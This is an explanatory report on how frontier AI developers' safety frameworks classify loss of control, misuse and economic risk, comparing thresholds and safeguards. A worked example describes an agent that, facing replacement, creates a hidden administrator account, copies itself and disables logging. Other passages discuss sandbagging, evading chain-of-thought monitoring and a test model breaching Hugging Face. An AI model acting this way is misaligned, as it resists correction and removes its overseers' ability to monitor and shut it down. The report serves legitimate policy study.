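# How frontier AI developers classify loss of control, misuse and economic risk

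## What do developers mean by loss of control, misuse and economic risk?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, operate computers with little supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (through Google DeepMind) are among the best known. These companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe the severe risks a developer assesses, the thresholds it uses and how it will respond. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most of the commitments are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements.

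A framework usually names an ability that could lead to severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems, and sets a capability threshold, the level of that ability at which the developer commits to further safeguards or review. The developer then tests its new models against the threshold. Developers revise these documents often, so any statement about one needs a date. Google issued version 1.0 of its framework in May 2024 and version 3.1 in April 2026, with two versions in between. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its core safety document, the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

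### The three categories

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, for example in a cyberattack. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) defines it as the risk of "threat actors using critical capabilities of deployed or exfiltrated models to cause harm". A model has been exfiltrated if its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) have left the company without permission. The definition therefore covers both a customer who abuses a paid account and a thief who runs a stolen copy.

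OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the 2026 document in which the company explains how it meets Californian and European law, uses "loss of control" for risks from "the inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The category also includes a model that evades the controls of its developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. An agent that drained one bank account would seem to fit the clause about theft, even if an engineer switched it off a minute later.

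It would not fit the stricter definition that Bengio and colleagues use, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for this to happen. The choice of definition matters whenever an agent misbehaves and its developer then stops it.

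Economic risk is harm from AI's effects on jobs, wages and markets, and it can arise without a malicious user or a misaligned model. Neither OpenAI's governance framework nor version 3.1 of Google's framework has a category for it. OpenAI's covers loss of control and three kinds of misuse, which are cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Google's covers the same three kinds of misuse and has a fourth category that combines misalignment with automated AI research.

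### Telling them apart

In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort AI risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because defending against a hostile person differs from defending against a hostile machine. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend ("knowingly" in a loose sense that includes a bias picked up in training). Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, so changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm. Job losses from widespread automation fit this description well. Shah and colleagues warn that the categories overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights.

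A risk's classification also depends partly on whether the harm comes from one event or builds up. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A slow fall in wages across thousands of employers could cost far more than $1 billion without meeting that criterion. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a risk that the company tracks to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable", so slow harm can meet the last criterion if nobody can reverse it. Harm from misuse can also build up gradually, as it does with fraud. Loss of control can be slow too, when people hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they gradually stop being in charge. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control, but their analysis concentrates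 on the active kind, in which a system undermines the people overseeing it.

The remaining test is whether anyone can trace the harm to one model. After a cyberattack, investigators can look for the account, the logs and the model behind it, but there is no comparable evidence to look for when employment falls. Bengio and colleagues cite two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment, and others that found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. Most of this research relies on estimates of how far AI could affect an occupation, because data on who uses it are scarce. Economists do not yet agree on how much AI as a whole has affected employment, so nobody can say how much of the effect comes from one company's latest release. This is a difficulty for frameworks built around testing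 one model at a time.

### What an evaluator has to measure

A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is how likely it is to do it. A model that can delete its own activity logs poses a very different risk if it never does so than if it does so once in ten thousand runs.

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to cause harm compared with that person's other tools, so it depends on which tools are included in the comparison. Google measures misuse against a baseline without generative AI. When OpenAI assesses whether a model helps novices make known biological or chemical threats, it compares the model with the tools available in 2021. On either baseline, a model can show large uplift even when a rival's public model already offers the same help. When Google later decides whether the risk of releasing the model is acceptable, it may consider what other companies'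 models can already do.

That later step concerns residual risk, the risk that remains after developers apply safeguards. Safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, limiting what it can access and protecting its weights from theft. If a model's residual risk exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI commits not to deploy it until further measures reduce that risk. For models that reach its most serious thresholds, Google adds a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use.

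An example shows how differently these measures apply. Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, to run its computer network. The agent has administrator passwords, installs updates, opens and closes accounts, and restores files from backup.

In one example of misuse, a criminal buys an employee's login and tells an AI agent to find the most valuable files, delete the backups and encrypt everything else, and the agent obeys. An evaluator would want to know whether the agent can do the job (capability) and how much better the criminal does with it than with ordinary hacking tools (uplift). Useful safeguards would be refusals, identity checks and an alarm on mass deletion. The agent needs no harmful aim of its own, and the risk depends more on how often criminals try than on anything the agent does unprompted.

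In a version of this case with no criminal, the company has told the agent to keep the network running, and its engineers plan to replace the agent on Friday, which will interrupt service. On Thursday the agent creates a hidden administrator account, copies itself to a spare server and switches off the log that would have shown both actions. If the engineers find and delete the account and the copy, they have caught a misaligned agent. They have lost control of it if they cannot find every copy, or cannot cut the agent off without wrecking the network. There is no uplift to measure, because the agent isn't helping anyone. The evaluator needs to assess the agent's propensity to act this way, its ability to evade monitoring, and the setting. Bengio and colleagues describe the setting by how critical the systems are, what the agent can reach, and what it has permission to do.

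In the last version, the agent works as intended, and the company cuts its network administrators from ten to two. The framework's safeguards do not prevent these job losses because the agent followed a lawful instruction. The effect on administrators as a group depends on how many companies adopt such agents, how fast they do so, and whether cheaper networks create enough new demand to employ people elsewhere. A capability test can show which tasks are at risk, but it cannot measure these factors.

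(The agent might also install a faulty update and take the network down for a day. Shah and colleagues would call that a mistake, since the system did not know its action would cause harm, and they expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most such cases.)

Developers also apply safeguards at different stages depending on the risk. For misuse, Google requires its check on deployment safeguards only before it releases a model to outside users. For automated AI research and misalignment, it also requires the check for high-risk use by its own staff. This makes sense because an agent can work against its operators before the model is released. OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains that during training, when the company is less sure how a model will behave, it relies on monitoring and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments).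 Once a model has broader access, the company relies more on the model's own alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

### Misalignment is one route to loss of control

Misalignment and loss of control are different, though writers often treat them as the same thing. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims or takes actions that its developer or user did not intend. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer control the model. Misalignment is common, but Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control, at least in its strict sense, as hypothetical. Their example of misalignment is an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and expose them. Nobody intended that output, but people could still turn the chatbot off.

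Misalignment becomes loss of control in the strict sense only if the system is also capable enough to defeat countermeasures and is deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity. Conversely, a system could undermine human control while doing exactly what its user intended, if the user told it to out of malice or from a belief that AI systems should be free of human restrictions.

Developers differ on how misalignment relates to loss of control. Shah and colleagues treat misalignment as the larger category, defining it broadly enough to include unintended, active loss of control. OpenAI starts from loss of control and lists misalignment, deception and self-improvement among its possible sources. OpenAI's arrangement is clearer for classifying risks because it allows for causes unrelated to misalignment.

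Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI systems plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. For example, a network agent that always follows its operator's instructions is less likely to hide a copy of itself, but it is also the agent that a criminal with a stolen login would choose. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this conflict is avoidable in principle and suggest reducing it through robustness, control methods and, above all, good governance. A developer that reported one combined figure for "AI safety" would hide the tradeoff.

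Some critics would drop the phrase "loss of control" from discussions of present systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, responded that terms such as "rogue" and "loss of human control" lead to "groupthink". Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports her explanation that people confuse autonomy with a faulty reward function (a badly chosen measure of success) in a system doing a task it was directed to do. She has a point that unintended behaviour does not mean nobody could have stopped the system. But a badly specified goal is one of the standard causes of misalignment, so the behaviour could still be called "misaligned" even if her explanation is correct.

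### Why automated AI research sits with loss of control

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of improving AI. One of Google's thresholds is a model that can do all the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Google is concerned about society's overall ability to manage AI risks rather than researchers' jobs. Version 3.1 of its framework puts automated AI research in the same domain as misalignment because either could reduce that ability.

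The mechanism is a feedback loop. AI systems that do research produce better and more numerous AI systems, which do more research. Shah and colleagues use a growth model from economics to examine whether such a loop could run away. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power c, so that research effort equals c × A. The model then gives:

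dA/dt = θ c^λ A^γ, where γ = 1 + λ − β

Here θ is a constant, λ is the return to extra research effort, and β is how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. If λ is larger than β, then γ is above 1 and growth keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of chips. The best data come from computer chess, where the ratio of λ to β is about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In several other fields the median estimate is above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model overstates growth by leaving out the computing power that experiments need, and understates it by assuming that the stock of chips never grows. The estimates support Shah and colleagues' conclusion that runaway growth is plausible, but not a stronger one.

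If AI self-improvement did happen, people would have very little time to notice and correct problems, and they would probably have to hand much of the checking to AI systems too. It is classed under loss of control because this would make it harder to direct, modify and shut down a system, which has little to do with how many researchers keep their jobs. The classification is still a convention. In April 2025 OpenAI tracked AI self-improvement as a separate category, alongside cybersecurity, and Google notes that a stolen model with this ability would also be dangerous in a criminal's hands.

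### The International AI Safety Report's grouping

Bengio and colleagues wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. They sort the risks of general-purpose AI into "malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks". Malicious use includes cyberattacks. Malfunctions include loss of control as well as everyday unreliability, such as invented facts and broken code. Systemic risks include labour-market impacts and risks to human autonomy. These categories closely match misuse, loss of control and economic risk, although "malfunction" is a poor description of a system escaping control because someone instructed it to.

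"Systemic" has two meanings. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that result from widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy. They point out that the EU AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. OpenAI follows the Act's usage, so its list of systemic risks includes cyber offence and loss of control but not job losses.

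## Where does OpenAI place loss of control?

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists loss of control as one of four risk categories, alongside cyber offence. The company's older Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release or continue training, has no category of that name. OpenAI tracks one part of the problem in that framework, AI self-improvement, and lists the other parts as topics for further research, including a model's ability to act for long periods without direction, copy itself and undermine its safeguards. This difference matters because OpenAI has attached fixed consequences to its thresholds only in the Preparedness Framework.

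### "Model autonomy" in the 2023 beta

OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework as a beta in December 2023. The company planned to test its models in several tracked risk categories, including "model autonomy" and persuasion, and to report a risk level for each before and after adding safeguards.

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* grouped three abilities under model autonomy: improving AI systems, carrying out long tasks without human direction, and surviving and replicating independently. The second version (2025) separates them. Model autonomy was a reasonable first attempt at classifying loss of control, since all three abilities affect whether people can stay in control. But a single risk level for autonomy could not show that a model might be excellent at research engineering yet unable to keep itself running on a rented server.

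The beta also dealt mainly with what a model could do on its own, and barely addressed whether it would act against its developer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of version 2, describes the beta's single sentence on alignment as "extremely frustrating".

### What version 2 tracks

Version 2 is dated 15 April 2025. For a capability to become a tracked category, OpenAI requires the risk it creates to meet five criteria:

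1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: at least one plausible scenario ends in severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021 or so.
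5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to undo it.

Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented kind of threat, and the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI intends to release the model. Version 2 did not specify safeguards for Critical models, and OpenAI committed to halting further development of any model that reached that threshold until it had specified them.

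Before a deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, which can find that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper testing by outside experts. If the model has crossed one, the group also judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

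Of the categories OpenAI tracks, AI self-improvement is the closest to loss of control. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would accept either of two signs of this: a research agent better than any human scientist, or a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI calls the speed-up a lagging indicator. In its example a generation takes four weeks, so OpenAI could produce about three more generations during three months spent confirming the trend.

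OpenAI explains the Critical threshold by saying that new risks, including risks to human control of the system itself, could appear faster than its staff could find and fix them. Yet at the High threshold, the only safeguard it requires for self-improvement is stronger security, such as protection against theft of the model.

OpenAI's requirements for cybersecurity are broader. At the High capability level, it requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. It reasons that a model that is skilled at hacking and can act alone for long periods could get past the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to manage every other risk. OpenAI therefore places part of loss of control in its cybersecurity category.

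### The research categories

Most of the rest is in what OpenAI calls research categories. These are capabilities that do not meet the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. Four of the five concern control:

| Research category | The ability in question | OpenAI's "potential response" |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long series of actions, enough for a severe threat such as a cyberattack, without human direction | If the model is High or Critical in any tracked category, require a report on safeguards against misalignment |
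| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown, gathering resources and committing crimes that together cause severe harm | Turn it into a tracked category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceiving overseers, colluding with AI monitors or planting weaknesses in safety code | If the model is High or Critical in any tracked category, require safeguards that withstand this behaviour |
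| Sandbagging | Performing differently in safety tests from how it performs in real use | Test in ways that overcome this, or assume a cautious upper estimate of its ability |

(The fifth is nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI moved here partly because it cannot fully study them without classified information.)

When the network agent from the previous section helps a criminal encrypt a company's files, the relevant ability is cybersecurity, which OpenAI tracks. When it switches off a log to hide what it has done, the relevant ability is undermining safeguards, which OpenAI researches but does not track. The copy on the spare server is harder to classify, because OpenAI counts replication separately only if the model manages it without any tracked ability. The copying would therefore fall under cybersecurity if the agent hacked its way onto the server, but not if it used its own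 administrator password.

OpenAI defines its tracked categories by ability alone, but it defines the research categories of sandbagging and undermining safeguards by both ability and propensity. This makes it harder to set thresholds for them. A model's best performance on a hacking test is firm evidence of what it can do, but a model that behaves well on a deception test may only have recognised the test.

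### Did version 2 downgrade autonomy?

The obligations became weaker for everything except self-improvement. OpenAI measures tracked capabilities for each deployment the framework covers and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. For research categories, it promises to develop threat models (accounts of how the harm could occur), work on better measurements, and publish summaries "where feasible". No threshold applies to resisting shutdown, however much better a model becomes at it.

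OpenAI gave two reasons for the change. First, it said that self-improvement poses a distinct risk, a rapid and hard-to-track acceleration in capabilities, and needs different tests from other kinds of autonomy. Second, it judged that the threat models for long-range autonomy and replication were not yet mature enough for it to track those capabilities, though it said both could qualify later.

The first reason is convincing, but the second is weaker because it concerns the state of the research more than the size of the danger. Losing control of a self-replicating system would be severe, new and very hard to reverse, so it seems to meet three of the five criteria. However, it is hard to measure, and under OpenAI's rules, failing one criterion is enough to keep a risk from being tracked. This strictness has some merit, because a threshold that nobody knows how to test can give false assurance,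 but it also means the company will act most slowly on the dangers it understands least.

Despite the charge of a downgrade, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the attention to misaligned models used inside the company a large improvement on the beta. The paper also objects that the proposed safeguards against misalignment are inadequate, that OpenAI does not say how confident it must be that safeguards work, and that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

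That last point is right about the requirements for the tracked categories. But under the research categories, OpenAI mentions a misalignment report for a model that is High in any tracked category, including biology. It lists this report as a "potential response", not a requirement.

When OpenAI does have to show that a misaligned model cannot cause severe harm, it can claim that the model is unable to act alone, that it reliably applies human values, that it follows instructions ruling out the harm, that human and AI overseers would stop it in time, or that it lacks the access it would need. Some of these claims are much easier to check than others. The claim about access is easier to check than the one about values, because an engineer can inspect a model's permissions directly.

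Fortune (2025) reported complaints about other cuts in version 2. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular purpose), though he was glad overall that the framework had been updated. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, commented on the removal of persuasion, which OpenAI did not keep even as a research category. OpenAI said that many of the problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions and that the risk did not fit its criteria. By the same reasoning, job losses would also fall outside the framework.

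### Loss of control in the Frontier Governance Framework

The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published on 28 May 2026, sets a much lower threshold for harm than version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. Its figure is 50 deaths from one incident, compared with thousands of deaths or grave injuries in the Preparedness Framework.

For cyber offence and loss of control, OpenAI describes three tiers of capability:

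| Tier | Loss of control | Cyber offence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks, but below expert level; has a basic awareness of its situation; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios | Gives help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help with attacks that use known methods |
| 2 | Broadly matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks; can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests | Gives small organisations substantial uplift, by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
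| 3 | Surpasses the best human experts on most complex projects and works alone for extended periods; monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out its evasion of human control | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |

Cyber tier 2 closely follows the High threshold in the Preparedness Framework, and cyber tier 3 repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word. OpenAI had no such thresholds to copy for loss of control, except for self-improvement, so it had to write new tiers, and it drew much of their content from the research categories. Tier 1 includes a model that subtly underperforms in a test when told to, which is a mild form of sandbagging. A tier 2 model can hide flaws in software well enough to survive expert review, as a model that undermined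 safeguards might. A tier 3 model can also gather resources while people actively try to stop it, which is part of replication and adaptation.

A model reaches cyber tier 3 by meeting either of two descriptions, but loss-of-control tiers 2 and 3 each seem to require both skill at ordinary work and skill at evading oversight. OpenAI does not explain how it would classify a model that does expert-level work but is poor at concealment or, more worryingly, one that hides its intentions well but is only a mediocre engineer.

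A tier 2 model can already evade chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. At tier 3, even monitoring the model and its reasoning together cannot reliably reveal evasion or rule it out. The tests therefore become less trustworthy as a model approaches the highest tier, and an evaluator who finds no sign of evasion may have tested a harmless model or one that hides its evasion well. Cyber tests have a similar problem, since a model could hide its hacking ability, but a working exploit at least proves that the ability exists.

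OpenAI says its loss-of-control tiers are "exploratory and may evolve substantially", except where they concern self-improvement. This exception is puzzling because none of the three tier descriptions mentions self-improvement. Presumably OpenAI means the High and Critical thresholds for self-improvement already set in its Preparedness Framework. If so, the only settled part of the loss-of-control category is self-improvement, which OpenAI was already tracking.

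OpenAI's governance framework lists both loss of control and harmful manipulation as exploratory categories, but loss of control is better developed. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from loss of control, as it does for cyber offence and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For manipulation, it has no tiers yet and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests before release.

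### How the two frameworks divide the work

When it published its governance framework, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The governance framework applies relevant parts of that approach to specific legal obligations. OpenAI adds that the Preparedness Framework may go beyond the law, may define catastrophic risk differently, and, unlike some legal definitions, does not depend on how much computing power went into a model.

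This arrangement works well for cyber offence, where both documents describe nearly the same levels of ability. A model found to have reached the top tier should also have reached the Critical threshold, with the consequences OpenAI has attached to it. The documents have no equivalent link for loss of control.

Suppose OpenAI concluded that a new model was at tier 2 for loss of control, meaning it could do an expert's work and reliably evade monitoring. Under the governance framework, the company could not deploy the model until the residual risk was acceptable. But the tier does not require any particular safeguard, and OpenAI describes the decision as a holistic judgement. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model this capable would probably be High for self-improvement, which by itself requires only better security. OpenAI would need the strongest protection, safeguards against misalignment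 before wide use inside the company, only if the model were also High for cybersecurity.

The gap matters most at tier 2 and narrows at tier 3. A model that outperforms the best experts on most complex projects would very likely count as a superhuman research scientist, which is one of the signs of Critical self-improvement, so OpenAI's strictest rules would apply.

Naming loss of control as a category still has some value, because OpenAI must record the results of its risk assessments in a model report and decide at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. The governance framework mostly applies to models OpenAI has released to outside users, but it also covers some internal use where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight.

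Another clause of version 2 fits misuse better than loss of control. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This makes some sense for cyber misuse, because refusing to help a hacker achieves less when the hacker can get the same help elsewhere. The clause also covers self-improvement, but the argument doesn't apply there, because one company losing control of its model does not make another company's model safer to leave unsupervised.

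### The rewrite announced in August 2026

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August because most of its Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023 and, the company said, no longer fits the systems it is building. OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical cyber threshold, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face during testing. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI presented its new safety measures as part of a wider tightening of standards and not solely as a response to the breach.

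Some of these measures took effect ahead of the new text. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as its Sol model. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text it produces, and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Constantin estimates that this takes roughly 20 per cent more computing power. The model that broke into Hugging Face had no such monitoring because, as chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. This counts against a system whose protections depend on first estimating a model's ability correctly.

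Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, still seems to be current, since no replacement appears among the posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page between 7 October and 9 November 2026. OpenAI applied version 2 on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. In version 2, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

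OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, is the best indication of where the rules may be heading. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet be as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents, and the company is working on a framework to codify them.

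Such a rule would change how OpenAI handles loss of control even if the tracked categories stayed the same. Under version 2, safeguards against a misaligned model depend largely on the model first crossing a threshold for some other ability, whereas the September proposal would require them once the next stage of training starts.

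## Where do Google DeepMind and Anthropic place loss of control?

Google and Anthropic each set a threshold for models that could act against the people overseeing them, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not. Google places this threshold a step below the one for cyberattacks, whereas Anthropic's main safety policy has a threshold for misaligned systems and none for cyber misuse. Neither company calls a threshold "loss of control" in these documents, although Anthropic uses the phrase in a separate framework written to comply with Californian law.

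### How misalignment entered Google's framework

Version 1.0 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework (17 May 2024) dealt mainly with misuse. In version 2.0 (4 February 2025), Google added deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in front of its overseers while pursuing aims they would reject. By version 3.0 (22 September 2025), misalignment had its own domain, which Google labelled exploratory. Google still uses that label for harmful manipulation, explaining that the research is at an early stage and the threshold may change substantially.

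Google ended the exploratory status in version 3.1 (17 April 2026). It merged misalignment with machine-learning research and development (ML R&D), its name for automated AI research, and set out how it decides whether the risk from a misaligned model is acceptable. As a result of the merger, Google now recognises severe harm from misalignment only in models that have also made AI research much faster or can do it unaided.

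### "Significant" and "severe" harm

Google built the framework around critical capability levels. To set one, the company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so. Version 3.1 added a lower tier, called tracked capability levels. Without safeguards, a model at a tracked level may pose a heightened risk of harm that is "significant" but not "severe".

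| Google's risk domain (version 3.1) | Tracked level ("significant" harm) | Critical level ("severe" harm) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber | None | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Yes, exploratory |
| ML R&D and misalignment | Stealth and situational awareness | Acceleration of AI research; automation of AI research |

Google gives no figure for either kind of harm, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework quantifies severe harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored every developer it covered below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, partly because many thresholds relied on subjective words such as "severe". The review predates version 3.1, but "significant" is also subjective.

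A model reaches the critical cyber level when it helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. For misalignment, Google instead asks whether a model reasons well enough about means and ends to discover and use relevant details of the setting in which it is running (situational awareness) and to get around basic oversight (stealth). A model reaches the tracked misalignment level if it has enough of both abilities that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

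Google places a model at the misalignment level as soon as it can't rule out the danger, whereas it needs evidence of uplift to place a model at the critical cyber level. A cautious evaluator would therefore expect models to reach the misalignment level fairly early.

The obligations that follow are lighter, though. For a model at the critical cyber level, Google must support its assessment of residual risk with a safety case. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level to catch models that might reach that level before the next full assessment. It also recommends a level of protection against model theft, using a scale from the research institute RAND that ranks security by the kind of attacker it should stop. For cyber, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. If a model at a critical level poses an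 unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to share relevant information with governments.

None of these four provisions applies at the stealth level. There, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk, considering the model's propensities, its abilities and the company's defences. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought on high-risk tasks. It also requires security that it judges adequate, but does not specify a security level.

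Google can also accept a model at the stealth level by judging it very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. Version 3.1 has no such option for misuse, which makes sense, since a model can help a hacker without having dangerous propensities itself. But the judgment about propensities is hard to make with confidence, because a model at this level is by definition good at working out its circumstances, which may include whether it is being tested.

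### Severe misalignment needs a talent for AI research

Google expects misalignment to reach a severe scale at the two critical levels for ML R&D. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the automation level if it can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams. Google recommends RAND's Security Level 3 for acceleration and Level 4 for automation, both stronger than anything it recommends for cyber.

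For these two levels, Google can use its own records as evidence. With most dangerous abilities, an evaluator has to worry that someone outside will try harder to draw the ability out of the model. Google doesn't expect anyone to try significantly harder at AI research than it does, so the speed of its own research is a reasonable guide.

This leaves a gap for a model that is excellent at evading people but mediocre at AI research. However good the network agent from the first section became at hiding copies of itself, its misalignment would stay at the tracked level, and Google would not need to make a safety case for it. If the agent were also very good at hacking, it might reach the critical cyber level, but that level concerns the help a model gives to attackers.

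A reasonable argument for Google's arrangement is that a model working inside an AI company has the best opportunity to do lasting damage, because it can influence the models that come after it. That opportunity grows as the model takes over more of the research. The argument is less convincing once companies let agents run power grids or government networks, where a model could do severe harm even if it couldn't train another model.

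### Where Google's internal-use rules apply

Google checks its safeguards against misalignment both before release and before high-risk internal use, which means work by its own staff that could enable a severe threat, such as building the company's security infrastructure or automating AI research. It checks its safeguards against misuse only before release. Google judges that background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with possible misuse by employees.

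Google also uses different evidence for misuse and misalignment when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For misuse, it may consider how the model compares with rivals' models. Its list for misalignment omits that comparison and instead includes what the model tends to do and how serious past incidents were.

Google doesn't require the check on deployment safeguards for further development, so a model can go on training before the company has judged its safeguards adequate. Security against theft does apply during development, and Google notes that this security also protects against a model copying its own weights out of the company. OpenAI, by contrast, requires safeguards during development for models at its Critical threshold.

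The other limit is timing. Google commits to a full capability assessment at only one fixed point, before a new model's first external release. It runs its risk process at other stages "as appropriate". But staff could use a model to automate research for months before any release, and the rule for high-risk internal use helps only if someone has already checked whether the model has reached the relevant capability level. Google's engineers may well check earlier, but version 3.1 doesn't specify when.

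*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* called safeguards against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" in December 2025, because developers mostly described open research questions. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework partly addresses this criticism by including a threshold, a process and a rule for accepting the risk. It lists monitoring, auditing, alignment training and limits on what a model can access as safeguards Google may use, but doesn't commit Google to any particular one.

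### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic's early policy committed the company to particular safeguards. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023 and organised it around AI Safety Levels (ASLs). From version 2.0 onwards, an ASL meant a set of safeguards that a model needed once it had certain abilities. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels.

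The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation. In version 2.0 (15 October 2024), Anthropic downgraded it to a "checkpoint". If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but would no longer be required to apply them. The company had decided that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not call for ASL-3 protection. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion six months later, when it made replication a research category.

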